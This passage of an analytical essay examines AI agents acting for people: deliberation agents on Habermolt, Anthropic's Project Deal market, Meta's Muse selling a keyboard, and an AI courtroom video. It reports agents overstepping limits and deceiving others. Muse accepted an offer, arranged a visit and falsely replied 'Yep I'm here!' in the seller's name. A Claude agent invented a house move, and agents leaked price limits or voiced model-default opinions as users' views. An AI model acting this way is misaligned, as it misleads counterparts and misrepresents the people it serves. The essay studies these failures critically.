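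But a second measure shows how a poor representative can escape notice. Jarrett and colleagues asked a large language model to compare the new group statements with the originals. When an agent replaced only one person, the statements seemed about equally close to the originals whichever model had written the critique. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from all the others. Someone who is alone in their view may therefore have no effect on the statement, and then neither does an agent that says the opposite of what they think. The "max" in the definition is meant to detect such an agent by considering other procedures, but the experiment used only one.

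An agent could get a perfect score without voicing the person's objections. Many people want their objections heard even when they expect to lose the argument, and may be angry to learn that an agent agreed with the majority in their name. To meet the standard, an agent must also reproduce the person's mistakes, so Pitkin's Jones, who is bad with numbers, would get a representative who is bad with numbers too. Jarrett and colleagues accept that their agents copy people's biases, and say they built them to simulate discussions rather than to replace anyone in real ones. They also say that the firmest test of a representative is whether people endorse it, which a model's estimate of their agreement cannot settle.

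### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for real users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's design and what happened when people used it. When the paper was written, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. A user's views pass through six steps.

1. The agent interviews the user in a chat. Its instructions tell it to keep the conversation casual and to save anything meaningful that the user says about their values.
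2. It stores what it learns in a memory, which is a single free-text document that it uses in every deliberation.
3. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences for the user. Alternatively, the user can send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.
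4. The agent can read everyone's opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group. It also ranks all the statements that agents have proposed.
5. The website combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that the Habermas Machine can use as well, and displays the winning statement.
6. Once a week, the user receives an email about something the agent has done. A language model scores the agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the riskiest one heads the email, with a link for correcting it.

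The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. Suppose nine agents rank statements A, B and C. Four rank them in the order A, B, C, three in the order B, C, A, and two in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The method then compares chains of wins, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A wins.

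Deliberations on Habermolt have no fixed end, and agents can propose new statements at any time. The website inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the user's agent next looks at the ranking. During that time, part of the user's ranking reflects no judgement by either the user or the agent.

The agent can misunderstand the user at each step. Suppose a user mentions in the interview that she would hate to live near a nuclear power station, and the agent stores this as "opposes nuclear power". Weeks later it joins a deliberation on energy and writes that governments should stop building reactors. In fact she wants governments to build more reactors, but not near her home. The weekly email may not help, because the model that scores the agent's actions compares them with the stored memory, which this opinion matches.

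The instructions for writing opinions create another risk. They forbid the agent to use "however" or to present both sides, and tell it to say that it has no clear position if the memory gives no clear signal. This is a sensible way to avoid the bland summaries that models produce by default, but if a user's view really is qualified, the agent will leave out the qualifications.

### Thirty-six opinions with the same opening

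Low and colleagues could not directly check whether the opinions were faithful, so they measured, again with embeddings, how similar opinions in the same deliberation were to one another. The 766 opinions that agents wrote autonomously, from memory alone, had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

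The agents may have been giving the model's default position and attributing it to their users, much as the trustee proxies did when they voted. Some users connect agents they run themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, and the 107 opinions from these agents were just as alike, at 0.747. Low and colleagues conclude that the convergence is probably a general property of language models on such topics.

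Research on AI agents that mostly represent nobody in particular supports this suspicion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The groups of agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in the human assemblies. They also moved further apart as they deliberated, whereas human groups tend to move closer together. Giving the agents personas did not make them behave like human groups. If an agent's memory contains little about a topic, its opinion could easily come from the same narrow range.

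Agents with longer memories of their users wrote very slightly more similar opinions, rather than more distinctive ones. The correlation between the length of the memory and an opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15. The link is weak, and people who write a lot about themselves may also resemble one another. A long memory may also contain nothing relevant to the question at hand. Low and colleagues note that nearly all the agents in the deliberation with the repeated opening had a "substantial" memory, but their threshold for this was 200 characters, or about two sentences.

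None of these figures measures fidelity, as the researchers acknowledge. If most users of a website about AI and politics agree on a question, faithful opinions will be similar. Errors can also make opinions more diverse, and an agent that assigned its user a position at random would score very well on diversity. Even the repeated opening is ambiguous, because the instructions require each opinion to begin with a clear claim, and agents answering the same question may begin with its subject. Two opinions that start with "Technical safety governance is" could still contradict each other.

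The comparison with interviews has further problems. Thirty-three opinions is a small sample, and the users chose which topics to discuss with their agents. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users alone could not produce a marked difference in diversity. This seems too strong, since people who ask for an interview on a topic may well have more unusual views about it. An interview also gives the agent new details to mention, which would make the opinions look less alike even if the positions behind them were the same. A fairer test would choose at random which users to interview and ask all of them to write down their position first. The researchers could then check whether each agent's opinion was closer to its own user's position than to other people's.

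Low and colleagues also tested whether the group statements represented the participants. They compared Habermolt's method with nine others across ten deliberations and asked two language models to judge the results. Habermolt's statements were rated the most representative, while a single model told to be specific wrote the ones a government could most easily act on. The researchers say that agents did not recognise the specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed about this. One preferred the specific statement to a standard summary in 26 per cent of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87 per cent. Both judges worked from the agents' memories and opinions, so a statement that repeated an agent's misunderstanding of its user would have counted as representative.

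### Eight users out of ninety-one

Habermolt protects users from misrepresentation mainly by letting them change anything their agents have written. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the website, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. Participants in Röttger's study of political writing also seldom changed the AI's paragraph, even though they had it in front of them.

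So few revisions could mean that the agents were usually right, but they could also mean that users didn't read the emails or didn't care enough to correct a deliberation they had never heard of. Treating the other 83 users' silence as approval would be a mistake, because ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and some of these users may not have known that their agent had spoken at all. Pitkin's condition that the principal does not object likewise assumes that the principal is able to object.

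Users made very few corrections to their agents. Low and colleagues examined 15 complaints, about half of which followed an email that drew attention to risky actions. Several users thought their agent had made them sound too absolute. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second consideration to the single position their agent had taken. These complaints are unsurprising, since the agents were instructed not to hedge, and Röttger's readers noticed similar exaggeration in AI-assisted paragraphs. Another user complained about the agent's expert prose, saying, "I don't even know what this is saying."

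Users could not always correct the agent by objecting. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its revision but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. When an agent responds to an objection by repairing its argument, it can make the text more persuasive without bringing it closer to the user's view.

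A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory too, so that later opinions reflect it, but it does not change what the agent has already said elsewhere. Suppose the user who wants more nuclear power stations, just not near her home, discovers the mistake after her agent has joined five deliberations. She corrects one opinion, and the agent updates its memory. The other four opinions still record her as opposing nuclear power, and the accompanying rankings still count towards the winning statements. Other agents may also have taken her supposed opinion into account when proposing statements.

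The website can't find the other four opinions for her because it stores the memory as one block of text, with no record of which sentence influenced which opinion. She would have to look through everything the agent had written, which would take longer the more useful the agent had been. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate items and linking each one to the contributions it shaped. The website could then show her every opinion that relied on "opposes nuclear power".

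The website would also need her reason for making the correction. It does not currently distinguish a user who says "my agent got this wrong" from one who says "I have changed my mind". An error was false from the beginning, so it should be corrected everywhere. An opinion she has since changed was accurate when the agent gave it. She may want to replace it in a deliberation that is still open, but the record of a finished one should probably keep what she thought at the time. Reading the group's statement may even have changed her mind, which is one purpose of deliberation.

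### Why people might mislead their own agents

All of this assumes that users tell their agents what they really think. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine depends on the same assumption, and that people might learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use. People could gain from deceiving their own representative in two ways.

The simpler one is to say less than the whole truth. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to tell their agent. Telling it more takes effort, and the agent fills any gaps with the model's default:

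agent's position = λ × person's position + (1 − λ) × model default

λ is between 0 and 1 and increases as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants the decision to be close to their own view without having to put in too much effort.

Suppose the model default is 0 and both people are at 3. If they took part themselves, they would decide on 3. But if revealing a position takes as much effort as Chen and colleagues assume in their simulations, each does best to reveal only two-thirds of their position, because each benefits from what the other reveals. Both agents then take position 2, so the group decides on 2. If one person is at 3 and the other at −3, each reveals eight-ninths to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is then 0, the same as if they had taken part themselves. So people who agree with each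 other but not with the model can get worse representation than people who disagree with each other.

Nobody in this model reveals everything, because it assumes that doing so would take infinite effort. But even honest people can end up with agents that express default opinions, because they leave the explaining to others. This may have happened on Habermolt, although longer memories did not lead to more distinctive opinions there, which suggests that it isn't the whole explanation.

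The second way is to lie to one's own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people whose software agents repeatedly play a game against each other and learn from the results. They show that users can often do better by misreporting their situation to their own agent, because the other agents adapt to whatever it does.

In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each earns 1/36, or about 0.028. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. But if the rival lies too, and each firm chooses the best lie in response to the other's, both claim a cost of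 2/5 and earn only 1/50, or 0.02, less than if both had been honest.

This result applies to agents that learn through repeated play, which Habermolt's agents do not do. But they do read one another's opinions before proposing statements. A user who wants a small tax cut might tell her agent that she wants to abolish the tax, hoping that the other agents will propose a larger cut as a compromise. There is no evidence yet that users do this. The voting rule offers some protection because a ranking records only the order of the statements, so an agent gains nothing by claiming that its user feels strongly. Tessler and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring rankings to adding up how much people like each option. However, a user can still exaggerate in the opinion itself.

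*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) concludes that a platform cannot assume that its users do best by being honest. It proposes that platforms estimate from samples how much users could gain by misdescribing themselves to their own proxies, and keep measuring this over time.

Lying on Habermolt would also carry a risk that the firms in the example do not face. The agent uses the same memory in every deliberation, so an exaggeration meant for one could affect the others. The user who claimed that she wanted to abolish a tax might find that, in several discussions she knew nothing about, her agent had opposed the public services that the tax funds.

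## AI agents that negotiate for buyers and sellers

A negotiation usually ends with a price, so a representative's performance is easier to measure there than in a deliberation. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a week-long market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling for real people, who then exchanged real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports the prices, which show who got the better deal, and reproduces some of the agents' messages, which show how the agents portrayed the people they represented.

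### A market with nobody to ask

Sixty-nine employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

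The agents traded in a channel on the company's Slack. They took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No agent could consult its principal during the bargaining or before committing to a trade. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. But the lack of consultation makes the market a useful test of how much an agent can do with only a short briefing. The volunteers had signed up to let the agents trade for them, so the agents clearly had authority to make deals.

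Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run counted, and participants learned which one after they had answered a survey about all four. In that run, Opus represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. However, AI company employees who volunteer for such an experiment are probably easier to please than most people.

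### Losses that people did not see

Anthropic compared what the same item sold for in different runs. An Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so each difference was more than a fifth of a typical price. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences might be too large if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

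An Opus agent sold one seller's lab-grown ruby for $65 in one run, and a Haiku agent sold it for $35 in another. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let the buyer negotiate the price down. Both agents worked from the same interview with the seller, so the opening price must have been at least partly the agent's own choice.

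An agent can get a low price without disobeying its owner. If the owner had set a minimum of $30 for the ruby, selling it for $35 would have been poor bargaining but within the agent's authority. Selling it for $25 would have broken an instruction, even if nobody was willing to pay more. Anthropic's sellers did give minimum prices, but Anthropic does not report in its write-up how often, if ever, an agent went below one. It cites Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who also found that larger models negotiate better, but negotiating well and staying within limits are separate abilities.

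Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage.

The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, someone whose agent sold too cheaply would give a score on one side of 4 and someone whose agent paid too much would give one on the other, so their complaints would cancel out in the average.

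Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people whose agent was Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this split could easily be due to chance.

Some of those 11 may have noticed the prices and not minded. A person who got the book they wanted from the Haiku agent could reasonably prefer that to saving a few dollars on things they wanted less. But these participants had a comparison that ordinary customers don't get. A customer whose agent sells a ruby for $35 can't see what another agent might have got for it, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent negotiated well.

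### Tough instructions and a cowboy

In the interviews, participants could say how they wanted their agents to bargain. Mark wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Brian asked for his agent to bargain hard and open with lowball offers.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive negotiation, then compared their results with everyone else's. The aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. The aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, but this difference could be chance. The aggressive sellers earned about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the difference in earnings shrank to about a dollar and was no longer significant.

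Anthropic takes this to mean that it didn't really matter how people told their agents to bargain. Another reading is that the numbers in the instructions mattered but the adjectives did not. An asking price is also an instruction, probably the clearest one a seller gives. The data don't show which reading is right, because sellers who asked for more may have had better things to sell. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

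Anthropic doubts that the agents were bad at following instructions, because some followed theirs exactly. A participant called Rowan asked for a "really dramatic" agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent lamented drought and dust storms in its advertisement for a toy dog. When another agent offered it a folding bike, it replied in character, wiping a tear from its eye and complaining of holes in its boots.

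However, an agent can talk like a cowboy without changing the offers it makes. The seller's agent wanted about $75 for the bike, the cowboy offered $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between. If Claude tends to split the difference whatever its principal says, it has a default way of bargaining, much as it has default positions on policy. Brian's agent might have sounded tough while trading much as Mark's did. Comparing the agents' successive offers, as well as the final prices, would show whether this happened.

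The agent's cowboy persona did not misrepresent Rowan, who had asked for it. Everyone in the market knew that AI agents were writing the messages, so nobody would have thought the cowboy was real. But another of the agent's listings, also written as the cowboy, described a painting of a jack-o'-lantern as an original that the seller had made. Buyers were supposed to believe that claim while recognizing that the cowboy was an act. This works as long as readers can easily tell the act from the facts about the goods.

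### A second snowboard and an imaginary house move

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one man discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic acknowledges that a human probably wouldn't have bought it twice, but finds it uncanny that Claude modeled his preferences so accurately.

The agent hardly misrepresented him to the seller, who sold a snowboard and lost nothing. If he had mentioned snowboarding in his interview, the agent may have had actual authority in the legal sense, since it could reasonably have believed that he wanted a board. The agent failed him by inferring what he needed from what he liked, which can lead to the wrong purchase even when the prediction of his taste is right.

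A good price would only partly make up for this. Suppose the board was worth $80 and his agent bought it for $50. If he could resell it for only $40, he would lose $10 despite the $30 discount, and he would have the trouble of finding a buyer. The agent could have prevented the mistake by asking him one question, but the rules of the experiment did not allow it.

The invented house move came up after one employee's agent offered a colleague a free day with her dog. During a long exchange about the offer, an agent acting for a participant called Alé apologised for a slow reply, saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". The agent also mentioned a chair that had become a talking point there. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online instead of acting as an AI that represents one. It warns of the risks of using such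 a system in real life without more safeguards.

This is substitution, like the invented doctor in the boiler letter. Alé's agent misrepresented Alé to the other participant, and to any colleague who read the channel, by making up a believable house move that nobody had asked for. The cowboy's hardships were just as false, but Rowan had asked for them and nobody would have taken them seriously.

The negotiation succeeded in that the outing with the dog went ahead, but the false statement remained. A colleague who asked Alé about the new place would have got a confused look. That is harmless in an office where everyone knows about the experiment, but an insurer or landlord who read the same statement might act on it.

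### The buyer outside the building

A buyer who gets a message from a seller's account on Facebook Marketplace has good reason to think the seller wrote it. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can act across a user's apps. Later that month, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard. He told the Associated Press that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

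Muse agreed to what Robb called a lowball price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes a screenshot of the message in which Muse later told Robb what happened. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. When Muse reported this to Robb late that night, it accepted the blame for the reply. It had already apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and offered to try again another day.

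Robb had permitted some of this. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had asked Muse to handle inquiries, given it his building's address as the pickup location, and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address.

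David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, at first said the team's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. After Meta's review, Singleton said there had been "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

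Singleton and Robb could both be right. Robb had used a setting to let Muse send Marketplace messages without asking him, but his complaint is about what those messages committed him to. That one setting covered describing a keyboard, accepting an offer and inviting a stranger to someone's home.

Under agency law, the question would be what Muse could reasonably have believed Robb wanted. Sharing the address is the easiest part to defend, since he had supplied it for pickups. Accepting an offer is more doubtful, because handling inquiries does not obviously include deciding the price. Fixing a time without checking that he would be in is very hard to defend, because somebody had to hand over the keyboard. The reply at 9:27 is worse still, because permission to send messages does not cover false ones. Robb would probably have wanted to send the apology, but the offer of another visit repeated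 the original mistake.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, at the launch, executives said people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, so Meta designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions and to carry out lower-risk ones that the user had already authorised. The difficulty in Robb's case was deciding whether a pickup was sensitive or lower-risk. He had clicked "Allow Always" before there was any buyer, offer or appointment to consider.

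There were other complaints about Muse acting without permission besides the Marketplace sale. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts in which Meta employees described problems with Muse, including made-up information about purchases. Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, adds that one employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had offered to message a seller about a coffee table in a conversation that was not theirs. Meta calls these isolated incidents and says many were hallucinations, which it has fixed.

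In one of the posts, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team attributed some of the inventions to built-in prompts that push Muse to engage users between sessions, saying it seemed to hallucinate messages in response. If this is right, the agent made things up because its provider wanted it to message users who had not asked for anything.

### What an agent may reveal, hold back or invent

An agent that kept every personal detail secret could not have sold Robb's keyboard, because the buyer eventually needed an address. *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that privacy research has concentrated too much on preventing leaks. (A "delegate" in the paper is any AI that acts for a user.) People also disclose private things on purpose, to get help or to build a relationship. In the paper's "passive" scenarios, the other side wants information and the agent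 should give little away. In its "proactive" scenarios, the agent pursues a goal for its user, such as getting a recommendation letter, and has to choose what to share.

Their system divides the work among four language-model agents:

- The situation assessor works out who the other party is, what they want and how sensitive the topic is.
- The strategy maker checks any rules that the user has set and weighs the benefits of disclosure against the risks. It then decides how much to reveal, in what detail and when.
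- The privacy retriever keeps the private information apart from the rest of the system and releases only what the strategy calls for, which makes it harder for someone to trick the agent into revealing more.
- The responder writes the message.

The decision about timing is the most relevant to Robb. Sharing his address was appropriate with a buyer who had agreed to come when he would be at home, but not with one who came when he was out. Zhang and colleagues discuss a theory of privacy based on this idea, *contextual integrity*, which holds that information should flow in ways that fit the norms of its context. Whoever puts the address in a template makes that judgement once, before anyone knows who will ask.

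But when the user has set no rule, a system like this still decides for them, acting as a trustee of their secrets. The experiments could not show whether it was a good trustee, because they used 100 generated conversations between invented people, 24 of which involved an adversary. A judge can say whether a disclosure in such a conversation seems sensible, but there is no real user who could object that they would never have made it.

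The 70 real people surveyed were least willing to use an AI representative in intimate relationships, and more willing in social and professional ones. This is understandable, but it may be a poor guide to risk. For example, a representative that gives your address to someone buying your keyboard is usually disclosing something a friend would already know.

In bargaining, the most important thing for an agent to keep secret is usually its principal's limit. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a keyboard and a buyer would pay up to $70. At a price *p* between these limits, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, so they always divide $30. If they settle on $55, each gains $15. If the buyer's agent reveals that the buyer would pay $70, the seller can hold out for $68, which reduces the buyer's gain to $2. The buyer still pays less than their limit and might well rate the deal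 as fair.

Some agents in Project Deal were careless with such information. Rowan's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, although this may have done little harm because everyone had the same budget. Another participant, Mikaela, told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and told the seller's agent about the $5 limit in the same message.

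The seller's agent expressed delight that the ping-pong balls would go to "a fellow Claude", a reason for welcoming the deal that had nothing to do with the person selling them. Models from one company represented both sides of every trade in this market. A law firm that did the same would have a conflict of interest. The price differences between Opus and Haiku suggest that the agents did bargain for their own sides, so the risk may have been small here. It would matter more in a negotiation over someone's salary than in a sale of ping-pong balls.

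Revealing information can also help a principal. A buyer who mentions that they can repair a bike may get one that nobody else wants, at a price that suits both sides. The seller's agent in the bike deal volunteered that the bike was about ten years old and needed work, and the cowboy used this to argue for a lower price. A seller interested only in money might object, but this seller was going to hand the bike to a colleague in person and would have had to explain its condition then.

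An agent can also betray its principal by saying something true. Suppose it reads in her email that she has just lost her job, and gets $20 off a desk by telling the seller. Many people would be furious, because they would rather pay the $20 than have a stranger know. She might have been willing to mention it to the seller herself, but she never agreed to let the agent do it.

Inventions are easier to judge, mainly by whether the counterpart might rely on them. The buyer waited another 11 minutes after the message that Robb was there. Lawyers may not lie to the other side about material facts, and it is hard to see why an AI agent should have more freedom. The house move probably made no difference to the outing with the dog, so Alé's agent did the counterpart little or no wrong. It still wronged Alé, who had a right not to have a life story made up to make a message friendly.

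### Whether the price is all that matters

People who dislike haggling or do it badly, like Pitkin's Jones with his numbers, don't want a negotiator who bargains as they would. On one view, they want only the best deal available, and complaints about tone don't matter as long as the agent stays within the law and the price limits.

This is convincing when the manner of negotiating is only a means to a result. Brian presumably asked for lowball offers in order to pay less. An agent that got the same price by being charming would have served him just as well, and perhaps better, since he has to keep working with the sellers.

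The agent's manner, however, was part of what Mark wanted. He said in his interview that he hoped to help other people explore hobbies and make things. An agent that earned him another $5 by haggling would have damaged the reputation he had asked it to protect, and he might not have found out until a colleague became less friendly. A lawyer would say that Mark had described an objective and Brian had suggested a tactic.

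An agent can't always tell whether a seller who says "Be friendly" means it as a sales tactic or as a principle about how to treat people. An interviewer could find out by asking, "Would you still want this if it cost you $10?" In Project Deal, the aggressive participants did no better once Anthropic allowed for their asking prices, so there was little sign that politeness cost anything. If that holds elsewhere, an agent will seldom be able to claim that it had to ignore its principal's wishes about tone to get a good deal.

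The argument from results also depends on someone being able to see the results. Project Deal's participants had trouble telling a good negotiator from a worse one even when they could compare the runs. They could easily have checked an agent's manner by reading its messages, just as Rowan could have seen at a glance whether the agent was playing a cowboy. Instructions about manner are therefore valuable to a principal who has few other ways to check an agent's work. But they are a poor basis for choosing an agent, because an agent can follow them well and still negotiate badly.

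A good price also benefits only the principal. If Muse had sold Robb's keyboard for the full asking price, Robb would have had less to complain about, but the buyer would still have stood outside the building at half past nine, reading a message that the seller was there.

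## An AI video that spoke for a dead man in court

Unlike Matt Robb, who learned within hours what an AI agent had said in his name and could complain about it, Christopher Pelkey was dead when an AI video spoke for him. CBS News' *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing* reports that Gabriel Horcasitas shot him at a red light in November 2021, after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. On 1 May 2025 an Arizona judge watched the video, in which Pelkey seemed to address his killer. In September 2026 an appeals court threw out Horcasitas's sentence because of the video.

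### A script about forgiveness

Before an American judge passes sentence, the victim or the victim's family can make a *victim impact statement* about what the crime did to them. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing things to say in hers. *After an Arizona man was shot* (Kim, 2025) reports that she got stuck when she sat down to write it. She had not forgiven Horcasitas and did not want to pretend she had, but she could hear her brother's voice in her head forgiving Horcasitas. So she also wrote a script for her brother.

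Her husband and his business partner, who had made similar videos of dead executives for corporate clients, had a few days to produce this one. They worked from a recording of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from Pelkey's funeral. They removed the sunglasses from his hat, trimmed his beard because it caused problems for the software, and added a laugh. The AI tools supplied the face and the voice, but Wales wrote every word, so the case shows what can go wrong even when a person chooses the words and AI only delivers them.

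The figure in the video introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It thanked the people who had come and told Horcasitas that in another life the two of them could probably have been friends. It said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," and added, "I always have, and I still do."

Wales told Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, that she left two things out on purpose. She thought her brother would have said "I forgive you", but she believed only he could make that choice. She also left out any request for a specific sentence, because she did not know how many years he would have wanted. The family asked for the maximum when speaking for itself.

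### What the judge heard

Judge Todd Lang told the court that he loved the video and felt it was genuine. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes him as saying that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" fit the character he had heard about that day. He also spoke to the family about their anger and their demand for the maximum sentence. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him as telling them, "You allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it," and then adding, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

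Neither of Wales's omissions kept the judge from attributing a position to Pelkey. Wales stopped short of having him forgive Horcasitas, but Judge Lang heard forgiveness anyway. She left out the length of the sentence because she had no idea what to put, and Lang treated this silence as Pelkey's. It would have been informative if a living victim had addressed the court without asking for the maximum, but here the silence showed only what Wales had decided not to write. Lang evidently knew this, since he said "as you saw it", but in his next sentence he talked about what Pelkey ("him") had or hadn't asked for.

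Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), though the ABA Journal cites a local television station's report that the sentence was one year longer than the state had requested. Manslaughter can carry up to 21 years in Arizona, but the state had alleged no aggravating factors, so ten and a half was the most Lang could impose. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Lang let the two sentences run concurrently, so the total was shorter than the state had wanted.

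Oddly, Lang imposed the longest sentence available after watching a message of forgiveness. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, told Martinson that Lang had in effect found three mitigating factors, and that the video seems to have cancelled them out. Lamm was defending Horcasitas, but his reading is plausible, because killing a man seems worse the kinder he appears. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she intended to sway the judge. If Lamm is right, the video presented a forgiving man and helped to get what his angry family wanted. A representative can describe someone's values accurately and still use them for a purpose that person might have rejected.

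### The appeal

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. He had thought "this is cringe" as the video played, but he did not object, because Arizona gives victims so much freedom over the form of their statements. Not objecting made the appeal harder, since the higher court would intervene only for fundamental error.

On appeal, the defence argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that a lifelike recreation gave the words an authority and authenticity that influenced the judge. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Pelkey's sister, Wales, and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing. The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales and Pelkey had been close, she believed he would have said these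 things, and they were consistent with a statement he had written, which his brother read out in court.

In *State v. Horcasitas*, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled on 30 September 2026. They upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing.

No Arizona court had ruled on an AI depiction of a victim before, so the judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs showed a dead police officer's children at his grave, and according to Gault they had come close to the limit of what a court may consider. But they recorded something that had happened, while the video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", and the judges held that the video exceeded that limit.

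According to the technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the judges accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him. Disclosing that AI had made it did not solve this. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as writing that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would say and his own voice. They could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it "played a role".

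The judges based their ruling on fairness to Horcasitas and did not have to decide whether the video was also unfair to Pelkey. The law on patients who cannot speak is more useful for that question.

### Deciding for people who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, somebody else has to accept or refuse treatment. The law has two standards for these decisions. *Substituted judgment* means choosing what this particular patient would have chosen, and *best interests* means choosing what would be good for them. American states commonly prefer substituted judgment when enough is known about the patient, and use best interests otherwise. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the standard, but requires whoever decides to consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values.

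Suppose a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. His sister, who knows how seriously he took his faith, must refuse it for him if she follows substituted judgment, but should agree to it if she follows a narrowly medical view of his best interests.

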